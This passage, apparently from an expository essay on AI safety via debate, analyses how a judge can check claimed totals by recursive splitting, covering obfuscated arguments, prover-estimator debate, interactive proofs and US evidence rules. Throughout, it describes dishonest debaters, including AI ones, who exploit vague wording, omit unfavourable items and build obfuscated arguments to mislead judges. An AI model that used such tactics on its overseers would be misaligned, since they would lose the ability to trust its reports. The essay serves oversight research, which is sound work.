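The true total could be a third number, such as 700. The owner and the critic could then each show that the other's total was wrong, and the judge would learn only that neither 900 nor 550 was right. But a debater who switched to 700 could disprove the other's total without having their own disproved, so zero-sum scoring gives both a reason to state the true total.

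### What the method requires

The catalogue must be complete, the judge must be able to check an item, and the critic must know which subtotals are false. The last requirement takes the most work, because the debaters have to classify all 1,000 reviews to work out the subtotals, while the judge reads one or two. Canetti and colleagues show that for some of the tasks they study, such as finding the better of two models whose workings are unknown, the two parties may have to examine almost every possible case. An AI system could easily classify 1,000 reviews, but classifying every action in a year of an agent's records would take much more work.

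A critic who doesn't know the true subtotals can still pick a review at random and make the owner keep splitting the total into smaller subtotals until they reach that review. If the owner claims 900 and the truth is 550, the owner must miscount at least 350 of the 1,000 reviews, so each attempt has at least a 35% chance of exposing an error. Seven attempts would expose one about 95% of the time. But if the owner claims 551, a single attempt may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance. Knowing the true subtotals therefore helps the critic most when the claimed total is close to the true one.

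The method also depends on holding debaters to what they have said, as in the cat-or-dog debates about hidden photographs. According to Kovařík and Carey, such a debate can end when a claim contradicts the debater's answer, contradicts an earlier commitment or is specific enough to check. In the hotel debate, each subtotal is a commitment, and the last one is specific enough to check.

### Disputed classifications and weights

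A critic can exploit honest disagreement about what counts as favourable. Suppose the owner counts 900 of 1,000 reviews as favourable, but the judge would exclude 50 of those as lukewarm. The critic can steer the debate to one of the 50. Because the method is exact, that one review is enough to make the judge reject the owner's total, even though it is only five percentage points too high.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies a way to tolerate such disagreement. The claimant splits the total, and random choices determine which item the judge checks. The claimant and the judge each score that item between 0 and 1, and the judge rejects with a probability equal to the difference. If the claimant's score is 1 and the judge's is 0.7, the judge rejects 30% of the time. Repeating the procedure shows whether rejections are more common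 than ordinary disagreement would explain.

This tolerance makes the method less precise. Let g be the gap between the largest error that the judge should accept and the smallest error that the judge should reject. If κ is the average disagreement between the two parties' scores, the usable gap is

g − 2κ.

Suppose the judge should accept a claim of 90% if it is exactly correct and reject it if the true share is 55%, a gap of 35 points. If the owner and judge disagree about 5% of reviews, the usable gap shrinks to 25 points, and the judge needs roughly twice as many checks. If the two shares are instead 55% and 45%, the gap is 10 points, and the same rate of disagreement leaves no usable gap.

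Some disagreements come from vague wording, which a debater can exploit deliberately. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes tests at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles. Dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement and later claim to have meant whatever suited them. The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent taken when the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate later focused on. A critic could ask a copy of the hotel's owner whether a review that praises the breakfast but complains of noise counts as favourable, then quote the answer if the owner later changes the definition. The team could only approximate this with people, but an AI system can be copied.

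Disputes about weights are harder to settle, because splitting a total also splits the disagreement. Suppose the owner values every review 0.02 higher than the critic does. Over 1,000 reviews, the difference adds up to 20 in log-odds, enough to reverse the verdict on the 550/450 hotel, whose balance is +10. After ten splits, the judge has to decide whether one review is worth 0.10 or 0.12, which hardly anyone could do. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports a similar problem in the physics debates, with honest arguments in which the two sides' final positions were no further apart than 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

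The debaters could avoid this by agreeing on a few grades of evidence, each with a fixed weight, before they start counting. The judge would then only have to decide each item's grade. But someone has to choose the weights, and a poor choice would affect the whole total.

### Items missing from the catalogue

A debate about totals covers only the items on the list, so it has the same weakness as Li and colleagues' list of papers. An owner with 100 favourable reviews and 900 complaints could list all the favourable reviews and only 11 complaints, then truthfully say that 90% of the list is favourable.

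The natural response is to let the critic add missing reviews before the catalogue closes. A single genuine review left out of the catalogue proves that it is incomplete. But the critic has to know about the missing review. If the owner holds the only copies of the complaints, the critic may suspect that some are missing without being able to name any.

It helps if someone other than the debaters records items as they arise. If a booking system numbers every stay and sends each guest a numbered review form, a gap in the numbers shows that a review is missing, even if nobody knows what was in it. Couteau and colleagues similarly point out that if everyone can observe every use of an AI model, an auditor evaluating it can collect examples directly instead of relying on a set the owner supplies. They also cite cases in which owners tailored their models to a biased set of evaluation questions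 and the results did not carry over to other questions.

### Errors that neither debater can locate

A critic may also know that a total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano called a general version of this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater builds a large argument with a few false steps, and neither side knows which ones they are. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

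A simple example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can run a test showing that the number has factors, so one of the two statements must be false. But knowing which one to dispute at every step would amount to finding a factor. If the debate continues down a randomly chosen branch, nearly every statement the judge checks will be true.

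The judge cannot distrust every long argument, because honest ones may be just as long. The honest debater would have to prove that the test is reliable, and the opponent could say that this proof contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example itself would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They were more concerned that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying and had no clear way to tell them from honest ones.

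A debater can choose a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then assumes the subclaim, uses it to support the answer and repeats the process. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has many false assumptions to argue from.

Hotel reviews avoid this problem if the critic can read and classify them all. Forged reviews could bring it back. Suppose the critic knows from booking figures that 350 of 900 favourable reviews are forged, but can't tell which. The judge can check a review by telephoning the guest. Each random call has a 39% chance of finding a forgery, so a few calls would probably be enough to find one. If a bare majority depended on a single forged review, a few random calls would almost certainly miss it.

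Barnes and Christiano draw the same distinction. They think a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. A count with a wide margin meets the second condition. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments like these. They add that debate is unnecessary if a developer can check enough steps, since both sides could write out their full arguments and an AI model trained to imitate human checkers could read them.

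### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and her opponent, Bob, estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, which Alice breaks down in turn. She gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong, by an amount that depends on the size of the error. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimate as the standard.

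Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks will probably be true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same with that subclaim, his next error will be about one point. Alice gains very little, and Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. The paper proves that, with somewhat more computation than Alice uses, Bob can on average give probabilities that she cannot tell from the truth.

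The change makes Alice's task harder when she is honest, because Bob can undermine a true claim by rating many of its subclaims slightly too low. The proof therefore requires the argument to be stable. An argument is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing.

ρ is the same quantity as the sensitivity that Li and colleagues use to set the number of checks. The sensitivity was 4 in their example, where 400 of 600 papers were supportive. For the claim that most of a hotel's 1,000 reviews are favourable, ρ is 2.25 if 900 are favourable, 11 if 550 are and 501 if 501 are. As under Li and colleagues' rules, Alice will tend to lose if every argument she can find for a true claim is unstable.

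A stable overall claim does not by itself make the method efficient for thousands of items. The computation guaranteed to be enough for Bob grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so Alice cannot present 1,000 reviews at once. She could instead split the total in half each round, but an exact total is correct only if both halves are, so each split has a ρ of 2. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows as ρ raised to the number of rounds, so ten rounds would take on the order of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, debates, about as many as there are reviews. To need fewer, Alice would have to divide the claim in a way that uses its wide margin.

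The guarantee also concerns training as a whole. The rewards push debaters towards correct answers on average, but the judge cannot always tell who is right in a particular debate. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

### Checking a claim without an opponent

Interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, let a verifier with limited resources question a more powerful party that it does not trust. When the claim is about how many items meet some condition, an interactive proof can greatly reduce the reading a judge would have to do with random sampling, even without a second debater.

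Suppose a hotel has a million reviews, the owner claims that 55% are favourable, and the judge wants to rule out a true share of 45% or less. The judge would need to read a random sample of 600 reviews to keep the risk of error to 5% each way. Couteau and colleagues describe a simple procedure in which the judge instead picks a larger random sample and asks the owner to label it. With 2,952 reviews, the sample's favourable share has at most a 2.5% chance of being more than 2.5 percentage points above the true share, and at most a 2.5% chance of being more than 2.5 points below it. The judge rejects the claim if the owner labels fewer than 52.5% of the sampled reviews favourable.

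If the true share is only 45%, the sample will very probably be at most 47.5% favourable, so the owner must mislabel at least 5% of it to pass. The judge reads 72 randomly chosen labelled reviews, instead of 600, and has at least a 97.5% chance of finding a false label. The total risk of error each way is still at most 5%. Couteau and colleagues prove that savings of this kind are the best possible, apart from constant factors. The number of items someone must label grows with 1/g², while the number the judge must check grows with 1/g.

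An opponent who knows the subtotals can do better than this procedure by exposing an error of a single review. But the procedure works without a skilled or honest opponent. It requires the judge and the owner to agree on labels, so an honest owner who labelled a few lukewarm reviews differently would fail. The version with random splitting allows for such differences.

Some claims about data are harder to verify than a claim about a proportion. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, ask how a client can check that a model from an untrusted supplier is nearly as accurate as the best model of its type. The client can easily estimate the model's error from a sample, but an error rate of 15% might be excellent or poor, depending on whether a better model exists. For one family of models, the supplier's help reduces the number of samples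 needed to roughly the square root of the number needed to test the model without it. For another family, verifying a model takes about as many samples as learning one from scratch.

Privacy can be another obstacle. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) points out that existing proofs about large data sets can reveal enough for the verifier to reconstruct how often every value occurs. A company might refuse to prove a claim about its customers' records if the proof would reveal that much.

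### A second debate about fairness

Kovařík and Carey suggest that when a debater may be presenting evidence selectively, the two sides could hold a second debate about whether that debater is arguing fairly. They doubt that this always helps, because fairness may be even harder to judge than the original question.

In the hotel brochure example, a critic who argues that the owner's ten favourable reviews are unrepresentative has to establish how many of the other reviews are complaints. With a catalogue, the two sides can settle this by splitting the total, and the judge doesn't have to rule separately on fairness. Without one, the second debate has the same weakness as the first, because whatever the overall balance, the critic can show ten relevant reviews that the owner left out and the owner can show ten complaints that the critic exaggerated.

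A debate about fairness should work better when the record contains the proof, as when an owner quotes "the room was spotless" and omits the rest of the sentence, "after we cleaned it ourselves". Barnes and Christiano use a narrower version of this debate for arguments whose claims are all true but misleading together. Their rules add a question to each round about which answer the stated claims support. An honest debater can then accept every claim and still dispute the conclusion, for example by saying that ten good reviews don't show that most guests were satisfied. The judge still doesn't learn how many guests were satisfied.

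Kovařík and Carey also mention testing the judge with an exam on the subject, since a debate that improved the judge's understanding should improve the score. For example, an examiner could ask someone who has read a brochure what share of the reviews are favourable. The examiner would need to know the answer already, so such exams are more useful for comparing debate rules than for deciding a new case.

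### How courts deal with selected evidence

Courts also have to decide between opponents who choose their evidence, and several of their rules address parts of this problem. In US civil cases, discovery lets each side demand relevant documents from the other before trial, within limits such as legal privilege and cost. In the hotel case, the critic could use it to obtain complaints that only the owner has. Discovery therefore partly solves the problem of the incomplete catalogue, but each side usually searches its own files, and the other has to trust or challenge the search.

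Under Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, known as the rule of completeness, once a party has introduced a statement, the opponent can require the rest of it, or another statement that in fairness the court should consider at the same time. This works well for the quotation about the spotless room. It is less practical for ten complete reviews chosen from 1,000, because completing that selection could mean reading out the other 990.

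Rule 1006 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence comes closest to a debate about totals. When records are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, a party may prove their content with a summary, chart or calculation. That party must make the originals or copies available for the other side to examine, and the judge can order it to produce them in court. For example, one party could tell the jury that 900 of 1,000 reviews are favourable, and an opponent who has examined the reviews could point to any that don't match the summary. As in the splitting method, one side summarises and the other checks, but the rule has no fixed procedure for narrowing a dispute to one record.

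US judges may also exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, explain how true evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational jury. A piece of evidence carries two signals. The first, its face value, comes from the fact that the evidence exists, which is more likely in some circumstances than in others. The second comes from the litigant's decision to disclose it, which may reveal what the litigant privately knows.

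In one example, a man accused of robbing a shop at 10 p.m. has a video of himself at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. Suppose such a video would exist for 60% of innocent defendants and 40% of guilty ones. At face value, it has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of innocence. Suppose also that guilty defendants always show the video, while innocent ones show it only half the time because they fear it looks like a prepared alibi. The correct ratio is then 30/40, or 0.75, which favours guilt. If the jury believes the reverse, that innocent defendants always show it and guilty ones do so half the time, it will reason correctly from that wrong belief to a ratio of 60/20, or 3.

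Bull and Watson conclude that a court concerned about the worst case should exclude evidence when what the jury might infer from its disclosure outweighs its face value. Under some conditions, the court should admit several documents only as a bundle, so that a litigant cannot show one and hide another. Requiring a hotel owner to print all of a preset block of reviews has a similar purpose. Their result is also a reason to be wary of relying on a judge's scepticism, because the judge may guess wrongly how the debaters select evidence. However, their model has only one litigant, so it does not show how far an opponent would correct the jury's mistake.

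### Tests with people and AI systems

OpenAI tested some of these procedures. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because dishonest debaters could evade questions. Focusing each round on one disputed claim and allowing cross-examination seemed to help, but obfuscated arguments then appeared. Most of the tests were informal trials meant to improve the rules, so they don't provide a reliable error rate.

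The evidence from AI systems comes from related methods. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses neural networks as both the untrusted prover and the verifier, and includes trials in which language models check computer code. The debate experiments with language models described earlier used arguments, quotations and fact-checks, but none required debaters to defend a total by splitting it into parts.

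The paper that proposes prover-estimator debate leaves experiments with language models to future work. Canetti and colleagues support their methods with mathematical proofs, as do Couteau and colleagues. According to Canetti and colleagues, a company already uses a related method commercially to give competing parties a reason to report computations truthfully. In that setting, a computer can check the disputed step exactly, but a judge reading a lukewarm hotel review has to decide what counts as favourable.
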